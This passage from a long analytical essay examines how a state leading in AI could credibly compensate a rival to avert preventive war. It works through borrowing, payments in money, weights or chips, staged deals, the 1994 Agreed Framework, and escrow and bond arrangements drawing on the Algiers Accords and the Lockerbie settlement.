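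Lenders face the risk that the leader refuses to pay as well as the risk that the shift never happens. In the case of a 20 percent chance of reaching 0.9, suppose lenders believe that a leader this strong would repay only half the time. They would have to ask for 20.8, which is more than the 16.63 it could pay. They would lend only if they believed that it would repay at least 63 percent of the time.

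Investors have historically had good reason to lend to the leading military power. *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege* (Pflueger and Yared, 2024) shows that this power has usually paid lower interest than other countries. Britain borrowed at lower rates than the United States before the First World War, and the reverse was true after the Second. The American advantage grows when geopolitical tension rises. Pflueger and Yared also find that countries that lose wars devalue their debts more than the winners do, and Slantchev, in *Borrowed Power*, expects a state to default more often after a defeat than after a victory or in peacetime. But Britain and the United States needed to borrow repeatedly, so their record is weak evidence that a leader with no need to borrow again would repay. Pflueger and Yared's model doesn't help answer this question, because it assumes that default is costly.

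A leader might still treat bondholders better than rivals, for reasons the model leaves out. A rival could spend the money on weapons, while paying a pension fund poses no threat. The debt is also a fixed sum, so it becomes easier to pay as AI makes the leader richer, whereas a promised share of the gains grows with them.

Many of the bondholders would be the leader's own citizens. In the United States, the holders of AI-related debt who stand to lose in a downturn include pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and banks, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). A government that defaulted on them would hurt its own voters and might start a banking crisis. Domestic institutions can also discourage default. Poast (2015), in *Central Banks at War*, argues that default brings a heavier punishment when a central bank is the only direct buyer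 of a government's debt, so lenders accept lower interest. Some scholars have long argued that democracies borrow more easily because constitutions constrain their rulers. Krainin and colleagues suggest that this could help democracies buy peace and may partly explain why the United States overtook Britain without a war. Studies of whether democracies borrow more cheaply have given mixed results.

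These reasons protect domestic lenders much better than foreign ones. But domestic savings are not strictly outside money, because they belong to one of the contestants. Krainin and colleagues ask why a state would need to borrow funds it already has, and why a victorious enemy could not seize them.

In a limited dispute, a government could reasonably borrow at home against future taxes and pay the rival with the proceeds. The disputed income in the running example is much smaller than the leader's whole economy, and a rival that won a war over it would not capture all Americans' pensions. If the dispute is about national survival, everything the leader owns is at stake and this approach no longer works.

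Debt can also be dangerous. Slantchev shows that a state may borrow so much for its military that it can't service the debt in peacetime, because its opponent won't concede enough without a fight. A leader that borrowed to pay its rival, rather than to arm, could end up in a similar position. In the model, the leader repays its lenders out of what the rival gives up later, so heavy debt would put it under pressure to demand every concession it could.

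### What investors already lend for AI

Investors already lend heavily against future AI income. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by EconoTimes. The 2026 total exceeds the $628 billion payment in the running example, which assumes a disputed income of $100 billion a year.

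Companies that run very large data centres are among the biggest borrowers. EconoTimes reports one estimate of $228 billion to $296 billion for the bonds issued in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. FactSet (2026) expected the same five companies to spend more than $690 billion on equipment and buildings in their 2026 financial years. Matt Brill, who manages bond investments at Invesco, reports in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that Amazon has issued about $99 billion of debt this year and Alphabet about $80 billion. He expects the large data centre companies to spend some $200 billion more than they take in during 2027 and to return to surplus by 2029. Like the leader in the model, these companies have valuable prospects but not enough cash.

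A few investors will wait a very long time to be repaid. BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026) reports that Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February. But the bond raised only £1 billion, about 4 percent of a $31.5 billion round of borrowing.

The supply of credit appears to have limits. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*, cites a warning from the rating agency S&P Global that investors are "growing leery" of how fast these companies are taking on debt, and that the companies now pay a higher premium over government bonds. They also owe more than the debt on their books. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies' commitments, such as leases, contracts and guarantees, have grown faster than their debt.

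These loans pay for something that can earn the money back. Brill reports that lenders increasingly want finished projects, faster repayment and more collateral. An up-front payment to a rival offers none of these, because it would leave the leader with a debt and no data centre. A company would struggle to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars on those terms.

A government can borrow without collateral because it can tax. Ma reports that the American budget deficit will be nearly $2 trillion this fiscal year, so borrowing $628 billion to pay a rival would be expensive but feasible, adding about a third to the new debt. If AI made the disputed income grow fivefold and the winner of a war kept the growth, the payment would be about $3.3 trillion. The government would then have to borrow more than two and a half times what it already plans to, in a year when AI companies were competing for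 the same savings.

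## What to pay with, and in what order

A leader that could raise $628 billion could pay its rival in forms other than cash, such as by building power stations, supplying medicines or providing AI technology. If the leader can take a payment back once it is strong, the rival should value it only as a promise. If a payment makes the rival stronger, it also changes the balance of power the two sides are bargaining over.

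### Comparing the payments

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what AI leaders could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) adds defensive technology and a say in decisions about AI. The table compares the main candidates. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without its maker's help.

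| Payment | Can the leader take it back? | Does it strengthen the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hard to recover once the rival has spent it or moved it out of reach | Indirectly, because money buys weapons and chips |
| Medicines, power grids and other goods | Delivered goods stay, but new supplies and spare parts can stop | Slowly, through a healthier and richer population |
| Access to models on the leader's servers | Yes, at any moment | Somewhat, while it lasts |
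| Model weights | No | Yes, at once |
| Chips | Only if they have built-in locks | Yes, until better chips make them outdated |
| Defensive technology | Mostly not, though updates can stop | Yes, mainly against attack |

Remote access is easy for a leader to offer, but it does little to solve the commitment problem. Dennis and colleagues list the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed among its advantages. They also warn that if a leader broke a promise to share AI, countries that had planned around it could end up more vulnerable than before. In the running example, the rival already counts on concessions worth 5.32 after the power shift. Access to models in later years would have to fit within that sum, so only the access that the rival enjoys this year would reduce the shortfall of 6.28.

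Weights are a much firmer payment, because nobody can recall a file that a rival has copied. But a model loses value as better ones appear. Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the leader's best, or narrow ones built for a single purpose, such as healthcare. This is safer for the leader, but a rival that is only slightly behind may already have something as good, and would most value the weights that the leader least wants to give away.

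Chips involve a similar trade-off. Justen mentions future chips with built-in controls that would allow only certain kinds of training. If the leader could tighten those controls later, the rival would again depend on the leader's goodwill.

Medicines and money seem less threatening, but it matters whether the leader sends medicine or the knowledge of how to make it. A shipment is gone once patients have taken it, while a rival that has learned to make the medicine can keep making it. Money is the most flexible payment, so the leader can't be sure what the rival will do with it. Justen notes that a very large, irrevocable gift of money starts to look like a transfer of power.

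Defensive technology might include protection against biological weapons or cyberattacks. Governments already share some safety information with rivals. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives China space-tracking data to prevent satellite collisions. Defences can still upset the balance of power, and Justen warns that better missile defence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Even joint research on AI safety carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines whether such work could advance a rival's AI capabilities or expose sensitive information.

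A payment that strengthens the rival can still help the leader. Suppose the payment in the running example raises the rival's chance of winning a war next year from 0.2 to 0.3 and leaves its chance this year at 0.7. The shortfall drops by 1.71, to 4.57, even if the payment has no other value to the rival. But if the payment also raises the rival's chance this year to 0.8, attacking now becomes more attractive and the shortfall is 6.37, slightly larger than without the payment. The leader should therefore prefer technology that protects the rival later but doesn't help it attack today, such as defences that take a year to install.

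### Small concessions and sudden jumps

A leader might worry that any payment that adds to the rival's power will lead to further demands. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this problem with two states that divide a territory. The land each state holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In each period, one state demands a new division, and the other accepts it or fights.

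Fearon finds that war never happens if a small transfer of land changes the odds of winning only slightly. The state making the demands asks for only as much as the other would give up rather than fight, then does the same in the next period from a slightly stronger position.

Because each concession weakens the state that makes it, it will give up only a little at a time. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, the discount factor is 0.95, and a war would cost the state facing the demands two years' income from the whole territory. If land did not affect military power, the other state could demand an extra tenth of the territory at once and would then stop. Because land does affect power, it can demand only half a percent of the territory a year, so it takes 20 years to gain the same tenth, but it keeps going until it has everything.

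Concessions lead to a stable division that both states accept if a little extra land makes only a small difference in war, but if it makes a large difference, the state that starts with more will gradually take all or nearly all of the rest. An AI leader that pays in computing power therefore needs to know how much military advantage a little more of it brings. If that advantage is large, one payment may not be enough.

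Some concessions are all or nothing, and these can cause war. A mountain pass or a strip of high ground like the Golan Heights may be small, but holding it may make a state much more likely to win a war. A state may fight rather than hand it over, because the other side can't credibly promise not to use the advantage to demand more. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in the chance of winning can lead to war if the states care enough about the future and one of them is already dissatisfied enough to fight.

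Powell shows that this result depends on how the model counts the cost of war. Fearon treats it as a fixed sum, which becomes trivial compared with income over an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction of all future income, small jumps do not cause war, and only a large one, such as the 11-point jump mentioned earlier, is sure to.

Chips are easy to deliver in small batches, so a leader can stop if the rival's power grows faster than expected. A powerful model is harder to hand over in parts. Justen lists ways to limit what a recipient can do with a model, such as slowing it down or restricting the number of copies that can run at once. The leader can enforce these limits on its own servers, but not once the rival has the weights. If the leader transfers weights, it can hand over power gradually only by starting with weaker or older models.

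### Trading discoveries for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge and the rival stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not use it to build weapons.

In their model, a leader and a laggard build up discoveries through research, which costs money, sometimes fails and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. Any discovery could bring transformative AI, which benefits whoever reaches it first and harms the other from then on. Nobody knows in advance how far away it is.

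Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good for it to give up the race. If the lead is three or more, the leader will probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries.

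The pact also depends on the stakes. If the harm from losing the race in Stafford and Trager's example falls from 4 per period to 1, the laggard accepts the pact however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth very little, a laggard far enough behind drops out without payment, and if they are worth too much, the pact fails whatever the gap.

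Stafford and Trager also test what happens if the leader pays in money. The gap then widens, because the leader keeps making discoveries and the laggard does not. As the laggard's chance of catching up shrinks, the leader has less reason to pay and may eventually stop. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before it falls too far behind. The leader foresees that, so the deal never starts. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can keep the money and go on racing. Sharing discoveries avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks its word.

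But giving rivals knowledge is not always better than paying them money, and in some versions of the example only money works. Money can also work when discoveries come slowly, because the payments will probably last a long time. Knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off.

The model includes no war and ends with the breakthrough, so it leaves out the period when the commitment problem is worst. The laggard keeps the benefit of shared discoveries forever, which makes them a true up-front payment. In the example, though, each one is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard, and losing the race reduces its payoff by 4, so it would need about nine to make up for the loss. It accepts fewer because it would probably lose the race anyway. A rival that could attack instead would ask for more.

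Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted the treaty as a simple ban. Countries without nuclear weapons, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, also committed members to sharing civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees, as well as the treaty, help to explain this.

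The same history shows the danger of strengthening the recipient. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. But another study found that the prospect of this help persuaded some countries to join the treaty, because after India's nuclear test in 1974 most major suppliers would help only countries that had accepted such limits.

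### What leaders might ask for in return

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI aim to help poorer countries, but Justen is more interested in what the United States could get in return. It might offer rivals defensive AI models if they stopped certain high-risk AI development and did not steal American model weights. It might also pay allies such as Taiwan in exchange for a secure supply of chips and support for its export controls. Justen hopes the resulting lead would give American developers time to work on safety.

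Justen doubts that money and medicines would persuade a rival such as China to give up its most advanced AI programme, because the United States could later break the deal. Justen therefore suggests also considering a transfer of real power, such as model weights or a veto over important AI decisions. The leader can't easily undo a transfer of weights, but a veto is weaker protection because a dominant leader could ignore it.

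Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States could offer rivals limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They also cite earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe on how sharing technology can backfire. Narrowing the gap can give a laggard that would otherwise have dropped out a reason to race.

Existing programmes are much smaller and are not aimed at rivals. The American partnership for sharing AI with developing countries, which Dennis and colleagues describe, pledged $100 million, less than one six-thousandth of the payment in the running example. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

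Trade can also reward restraint. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review a proposal to certify countries that enforce AI safety standards. Certified countries would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could give a country a continuing reason to comply, and would work best while the leader still wanted access to the rival's market.

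### Paying early or late

The leader has good reason to pay late, because a rival paid in full at the start can keep the money and race anyway.

Debraj Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002) gives a general version of this argument. It studies a long relationship in which one side can commit to each current deal and the other might break it. The best arrangements eventually give as much as possible to the side that might cheat, because the prospect of those rewards keeps it honest until then. Employers use the same idea when they offer loyal workers higher pay later in their careers.

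With AI, the leader might cheat too, by withholding the final reward. Late payment keeps the rival honest only if the rival believes the money will come, so the leader also has reason to pay early.

One compromise is to pay in stages. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines two people who each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they split the gifts into many small ones and take turns, neither risks more than one small gift.

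Staged payments can work in the running example if power shifts gradually. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.3 to 0.8, as in the earlier calculation. The total shortfall is 3.74. The table shows how the leader could spread it out so that the rival is just willing to keep the peace each year. The rival also gets all of the income in each year shown.

| Year | Rival's chance of winning | Value of fighting | Extra payment needed |
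|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0 |

Neither side has to trust a distant promise, because the leader makes each extra payment while the rival can still credibly threaten to attack, and in each of those years the leader does better by paying than by fighting. If the rival took the first year's money and attacked anyway, the leader would lose 2.34, which is the year's income of 1 plus the extra payment. The leader would have to borrow again each year, though, so a financial crisis in the second or third year could break the deal.

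This schedule does not work if the leader's power jumps in a single year. The rival must receive the whole 6.28 before the jump, because afterwards its threat is too weak to make the leader pay. The leader then risks losing 7.28 if the rival attacks after taking the money. Neither early nor late payment is safe when AI progress is this sudden, which is a reason to have a third party hold the money.

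### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States and North Korea tried a staged exchange in the Agreed Framework, which they signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea had a reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant for extracting it and two larger reactors under construction. It froze all of these and let inspectors monitor them. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to arrange for two modern reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.

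The order of the steps limited how much each side risked. North Korea received the oil in instalments, and heavy fuel oil has little military use. It did not have to give inspectors a full account of its past nuclear activities until much of the work on the new reactors was finished, and it would not receive the reactors' most important nuclear parts until it had given that account. It would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete, and until then it could restart them.

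Both sides had complaints. The oil often came late, partly because the American Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. Workers broke ground in 1997 but did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. That October, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission.

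In November 2002, the international consortium that supplied the oil decided to stop deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The staging didn't prevent North Korea from working on enrichment, but it limited the damage. The United States lost the oil it had paid for and never delivered a reactor. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for about eight years. It could reverse the freeze on paper, but the freeze did lasting harm to its weapons programme. The two unfinished reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed so badly that North Korea never completed them.

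A pause in AI might not have this effect. Idle chips lose value, but researchers keep their knowledge and can go back to work quickly. Justen gives an example of an agreement built from reversible steps, in which China would at first halt its programme without fully dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This would reassure China, but it would also make it easier for China to take the payments and then race.

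The Agreed Framework is also only a partial test of payments by a rising leader, because the United States was already far stronger than North Korea in 1994 and the deal was meant to stop North Korea from gaining power. The delays do show that a rich country may fail to deliver on time even when the cost is small and the other side can still retaliate by restarting its reactors.

### Does paying invite threats?

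Paying a rival not to attack can look like paying a blackmailer, who may come back for more. Justen has a related worry, that countries expecting the United States to pay them to slow down their AI programmes may speed them up first to get a better price.

In the running example, a similar incentive could be strong. If the rival raises its chance of winning a war today from 0.7 to 0.75, the leader must pay it 0.9 more to keep the peace, so the rival would be willing to spend almost that much on weapons just to improve its bargaining position. The leader could base the payment on the rival's strength at some earlier date, but a rival that had since armed could threaten to attack unless it got more. Reaching a deal quickly would at least give the rival less time to arm.

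British and French policy towards Germany in the 1930s is a famous warning against such payments. Powell thinks the two governments made larger and larger concessions partly because they were unsure what Hitler wanted. As they learned more, Britain became convinced it could not satisfy him, so clearer information about his aims would not have produced a deal. If an AI leader's rival wants something the leader will never give up, payments can only delay a conflict.

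The concessions also made Germany stronger. Powell uses Czechoslovakia as an example of something that adds to the military power of whoever controls it, so giving it up was closer to handing over model weights than to supplying medicine.

Britain faced a Germany that was growing stronger, whereas an AI leader's rival expects to grow weaker. In the example, the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2 after the payment, so its later threats would carry much less weight. But this depends on AI bringing the expected power. If progress stalled and the rival's chance stayed at 0.7, the rival would have the 6.28 and could threaten the leader as much as before.

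Other countries might also start making threats if they saw that threats worked. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that a state facing several challengers may still do well to satisfy some of them, because it lacks the resources to fight them all. An AI leader could satisfy its most dangerous rival and resist the others, but the weaker countries would then learn that they receive nothing unless they can harm the leader.

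Some treaty proposals would offer benefits to any country that meets agreed safety standards. This would reward restraint more directly, but a powerful rival could still hold out for more than the standard offer. The leader would then have to decide whether the rival's cooperation was worth the extra benefits.

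## Escrow: money held until promises are kept

A rival paid early can take the money and attack, while a leader due to pay later may by then be strong enough to refuse. Escrow is an old way to address this problem, in which a third party accepted by both sides holds the money and releases it only after an agreed event.

The deposit may be cash, gold, equipment or anything else of value, and the holder may be a bank, a court or a neutral government. Both sides agree on the trigger (the event that decides who gets the deposit), what evidence will prove it has happened, how the holder will release the deposit, and what happens to the deposit if the trigger never occurs.

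An AI leader could place a rival's payment in escrow, which the rival would collect after keeping its side of the bargain. The leader could also deposit its own money as a bond, which it would lose if it exploited its power and get back otherwise. Governments have more experience with holding payments than with bonds.

### The Algiers Accords

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. Iran wanted its money before it freed the hostages, but the United States wanted the hostages freed first. Algeria mediated, and the terms appear in Trans-Lex's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981).

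The United States would move Iranian gold, securities and bank deposits into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the account held $7.955 billion, Iran would have to send the 52 remaining hostages home immediately. The money would leave escrow when the Algerian government certified that the hostages had left safely.

Until then, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and the money would go back to the United States. But if the Americans gave notice and the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still be entitled to the release of the money. Without that rule, the United States could have cancelled the deal while the hostages were on their way to the airport.

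The United States transferred the assets to an escrow account at the Bank of England on 20 January 1981, according to an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986). The hostages left Iran the same day. Of the money, $3.667 billion went to repay loans from groups of banks, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts, and about $2.87 billion was left for Iran's central bank.

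The accords also had Iran put up something closer to a bond. American companies and citizens had claims against Iran, for example over unpaid contracts and seized property, and the two governments sent these to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. To secure payment if Iran lost, half of the Iranian money arriving from banks inside the United States went into a security account until the balance reached $1 billion. If the balance later fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up. Iran would get the remainder back only after the tribunal's president certified that every award had been paid.

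According to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), the two governments chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that held this account. Under the agreement, published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, both banks were immune from the courts of the countries that signed it, so a claimant could not easily sue to make the holder release the money.

The account was still in use fifteen years later. As part of a settlement before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), Iran asked the United States to help move the remaining money for disputed bank debts into the account.

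Iran's duty to top up the account was weaker than the rest of the arrangement. A Dutch bank held the money already deposited, but the Americans had only Iran's promise to make any later deposits. An AI leader whose bond had to grow over time would be making the same kind of promise while becoming harder to hold to it.

### The Lockerbie settlement

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan of the murders, and the United Nations (UN) continued to demand that Libya pay compensation. Schwartz, a State Department lawyer who took part in the American dealings with Libya, describes what followed in *Dealing with a “Rogue State”*.

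The victims' families let their lawyers negotiate directly with Libya. In August 2003 Libya deposited $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each victim, at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which serves the world's central banks. The money was to reach the families in three parts as governments lifted their sanctions on Libya.

| Trigger | Amount per victim | When it happened | Result |
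|---|---|---|---|
| The UN ends its sanctions | $4 million | September 2003 | Libya's deposit paid the families |
| The United States ends specified economic sanctions | $4 million | September 2004 | Libya's deposit paid the families |
| The United States removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | June 2006 | The escrow had already expired |

Each side thought the escrow's deadline would help it. Libya expected the families to press Washington to lift the sanctions before the deadline. The families expected Libya to hurry to satisfy Washington, because after the deadline the families would have nothing more to gain and could become powerful opponents of lifting the sanctions.

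Neither side controlled the events that would release the money. The American government had stayed out of the negotiations, and it told the families that their settlement would not influence its decisions on sanctions. France delayed even the first payment by threatening to veto the UN resolution unless Libya paid more to the victims of a French airliner bombing.

By September 2004 Libya had largely dismantled its banned weapons programmes, but the United States kept it on the terrorism list for almost two more years. VOA reported that Libya then announced that the fund no longer existed, but did not rule out further payments. The Senate passed a non-binding resolution asking the president to refuse Libya's diplomatic credentials unless it tried in good faith to settle the dispute. Two years later, Libya had paid 268 families $8 million each and was still withholding the last $2 million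 from each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya*.

The dispute ended in August 2008 with a new agreement between Libya and the United States. *Libya* (Blanchard 2009) reports that the agreement settled this and other terrorism claims for $1.5 billion, and that the American government confirmed on 31 October that it had the money. The families could rely on the escrow for the first 80 percent of their money, but needed political pressure on Libya to get the rest.

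A deadline would be at least as awkward in an agreement about AI, because nobody knows when the power shift will come. If the escrow expired before the leader became strong, the leader would get its money back and could then break its promise without losing the money.

### Holding the rival's payment

In the running example, a leader that pays the shortfall of 6.28 outright, on top of the year's disputed income of 1, risks losing both if the rival attacks anyway.

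An escrow reduces that risk. The leader deposits 6.28 now, which grows with interest to 6.61 by next year. If the rival has not attacked by then, the holder pays it the money, and otherwise returns the money to the leader. Waiting is worth 12.6 to the rival, the same as attacking, and the leader risks only the 1.

Escrow works only if the rival trusts the holder. The money comes due after the power shift, when the leader may be able to frighten the holder into giving the deposit back. If the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, the leader must deposit 6.98 instead of 6.28. The risk is smaller if the holder pays out soon after the shift, when the rival no longer has much to gain from attacking and the leader has had little time to use its new strength.

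The choice of escrow holder also matters more now than it did in 1981, when Iran accepted the Bank of England. Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, so a rival would probably refuse a bank in any country allied with the leader.

### The leader's bond

A bond addresses the risk that a leader will stop paying once it is strong. The rival can expect 12.6 from attacking now. To match that, the leader can hand over this year's income and promise the rest for later. The promise must be worth 11.6 today, or 12.21 when the payments start next year. The disputed income will then be worth 20, so keeping the promise leaves the leader with 7.79, while breaking it and using force would bring 14.4. The leader will therefore keep its word only if it loses at least the difference, 6.61, by breaking it. A deposit of 6.28 today will be worth that much next year.

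Without a bond, the leader would have to pay the same sum, 6.28, up front. Each unit it deposits makes one more unit of its promise believable, and each unit it pays in advance is one it no longer has to promise. It could also combine the two, for instance by paying 3.28 and depositing 3. In every case it needs 6.28 this year and ends up with 7.40 at today's value.

The advantage of a bond over an advance payment is that the leader still owns the money. If AI progress stalled and the power shift never came, the leader could get the bond back, whereas an advance payment of 6.28 would be lost. A bond also avoids giving the rival a large sum to spend on weapons.

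Borrowing the deposit can remove its deterrent effect, however. Suppose the leader borrows 6.28 from investors, deposits it, and breaks its promise the following year. It loses the deposit but still owes the investors 6.61. If it repays them, the bond has worked as intended. If it defaults on them too, the investors bear the loss and the leader loses nothing. A rival that relies on a bond therefore has to consider whether the leader will repay its investors, whereas a rival paid up front already has the money and is unaffected by a later default.

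### How long the bond must last

In the example, the leader promises the rival about 61 percent of the disputed income every year, forever. In any later year, the leader could still get 14.4 by force but only 7.79 by keeping its promise, so the difference of 6.61 must stay in escrow for as long as the promise runs.

Suppose the holder returned the bond after five years of payments. The leader would keep its word for those five years, then take back everything above the 5.6 it can credibly leave the rival. Foreseeing this, the rival would expect 7.74 in total, including this year's income. That is 4.86 less than it expects from a war, so it would attack.

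But a deposit that is never returned cannot restrain the leader either, unless the leader gets something from it in the meantime. Otherwise the leader loses the same money whether or not it keeps its promise. One solution is for the holder to pay the leader the interest, about 0.35 a year on 6.61, for as long as it keeps its promise.

A shorter promise would let the bond shrink over time. If the leader gave the rival all the disputed income for 12 years after the power shift, the rival would have enough, and from then on the leader could safely keep what it was able to take by force. The leader's temptation to break the promise would fall with each payment, so the holder could return the bond gradually. The bond would still need to be about 3.8 after six years, and zero after twelve. The leader would receive none of the disputed income during those 12 years, which might be hard to explain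 to voters.

### A bond against domination

The example counts only the disputed income, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might want much more. Patell and Guest model this case. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The leader chooses a sum to deposit, and the rival sees the sum and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage. It can then trample the rival and lose the deposit, or leave the rival alone and get the deposit back.

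An aggressive leader will hold back only if the deposit is at least as large as its gain from dominating the rival. If domination is worth 5, as in the earlier illustration, a deposit of 4 would still leave a profit of 1. Both kinds of leader deposit the same amount, so the rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know because neither kind would gain from dominating it.

In one version of the model, the bond can reveal whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. If an aggressive leader fears losing its advantage more than it fears a war now, it will refuse to post a bond that forbids it to use the advantage, and only a restrained leader will accept. The rival then knows which type it faces, and if the leader is aggressive, a preventive war follows.

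A later government may be more aggressive than the one that signs, so the bond has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive government that could plausibly inherit it. That may be far more than the signing government thinks necessary.

### When today's fortune becomes small change

Patell and Guest doubt that any politically acceptable deposit would be large enough to hold back a leader that AI had made very rich.

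This problem is more serious if the leader has promised a share of the disputed income than if it has promised a fixed sum. Suppose the income becomes five times as large from next year on. If the leader had promised 61 percent of the income, whatever its size, it would gain about 33 by breaking the promise, and the bond of 6.61 would cover a fifth of that. If it had promised a fixed sum worth 12.21, it would keep nearly 88 of the 100 by paying, compared with 72 by fighting, so it would not need a bond. But a rival that expects such growth will probably ask for a share, and then the bond has to grow too.

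Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the leader's economy grows, but this has the same weakness as Iran's duty to top up its account. They also suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A government might care a great deal about losing its founding documents, but it is hard to believe that it would give up control over the world to keep them.

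### Deciding whether the leader has broken its word

The Algerian government only had to see whether 52 people had left Iran, and the triggers in the Lockerbie settlement were public decisions to lift sanctions. But the holder of a leader's bond would have to establish, year after year, that the leader had not done something, and a powerful AI system might carry out sabotage or political manipulation without leaving much trace. Schwartz similarly observes, in discussing Libya, that nobody can show with complete clarity that a country has stopped all support for terrorism.

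The leader could also lose its bond to a false accusation. Patell and Guest warn that the larger the penalty, the more certain a government will want to be that an adversary cannot fake the evidence. In the example, if the bond were no larger than necessary, the rival would gain nothing by faking a violation. It would collect the bond of 6.61, but it would lose promised income worth 12.21 and get at most 5.6 from the leader instead. If the bond were twice as large, the rival could gain. The two sides could avoid this by having the holder destroy a forfeited bond or give it to somebody else.

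### Taking the deposit back by force

An aggressive leader with powerful AI might steal the deposit back. If it had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the bond in the example would have to double to about 12.6 times the disputed annual income, deposited today. That is $1.26 trillion if the disputed income is $100 billion a year. If the leader were sure to recover the deposit, no amount would be enough.

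Neither the Algiers escrow nor the Lockerbie escrow faced this danger. The United States in 1981 was already far stronger than Algeria or the Netherlands, but it wanted the hostages more than it wanted Iran's assets. It moved the money and got the hostages back on the same day, so the balance of power had no time to change. The security account lasted much longer, but the money in it was Iran's, and Iran could not force the Dutch central bank to return it. Libya could not have seized its deposit from a Swiss vault either, though it got out of the last payment by waiting for the deadline to pass. An AI leader would also be depositing its own money, but its power over the holder would grow for as long as the money stayed there.

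The asset the leader deposits also matters. Gold in a foreign vault is harder to cancel than dollars in a foreign bank, because those dollars are ultimately claims on American institutions, and an American government could refuse to honour them without using force.

Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack on the rival. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Dividing the deposit among several countries would make this harder still. But the holders would have to notice the attack quickly and be willing to anger the most powerful state in the world.

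The rival would be the most determined holder, but it is usually the wrong one because it could keep the 6.28 and attack anyway. Holding the money would raise the value of an attack to the rival from 12.6 to 18.88. The rival could safely hold only something that the leader values and that is useless to everyone else.

### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal tries to solve the problem of when to return the deposit. The United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run its models. It would not need the chips back, so the deposit could stay in place indefinitely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy them.

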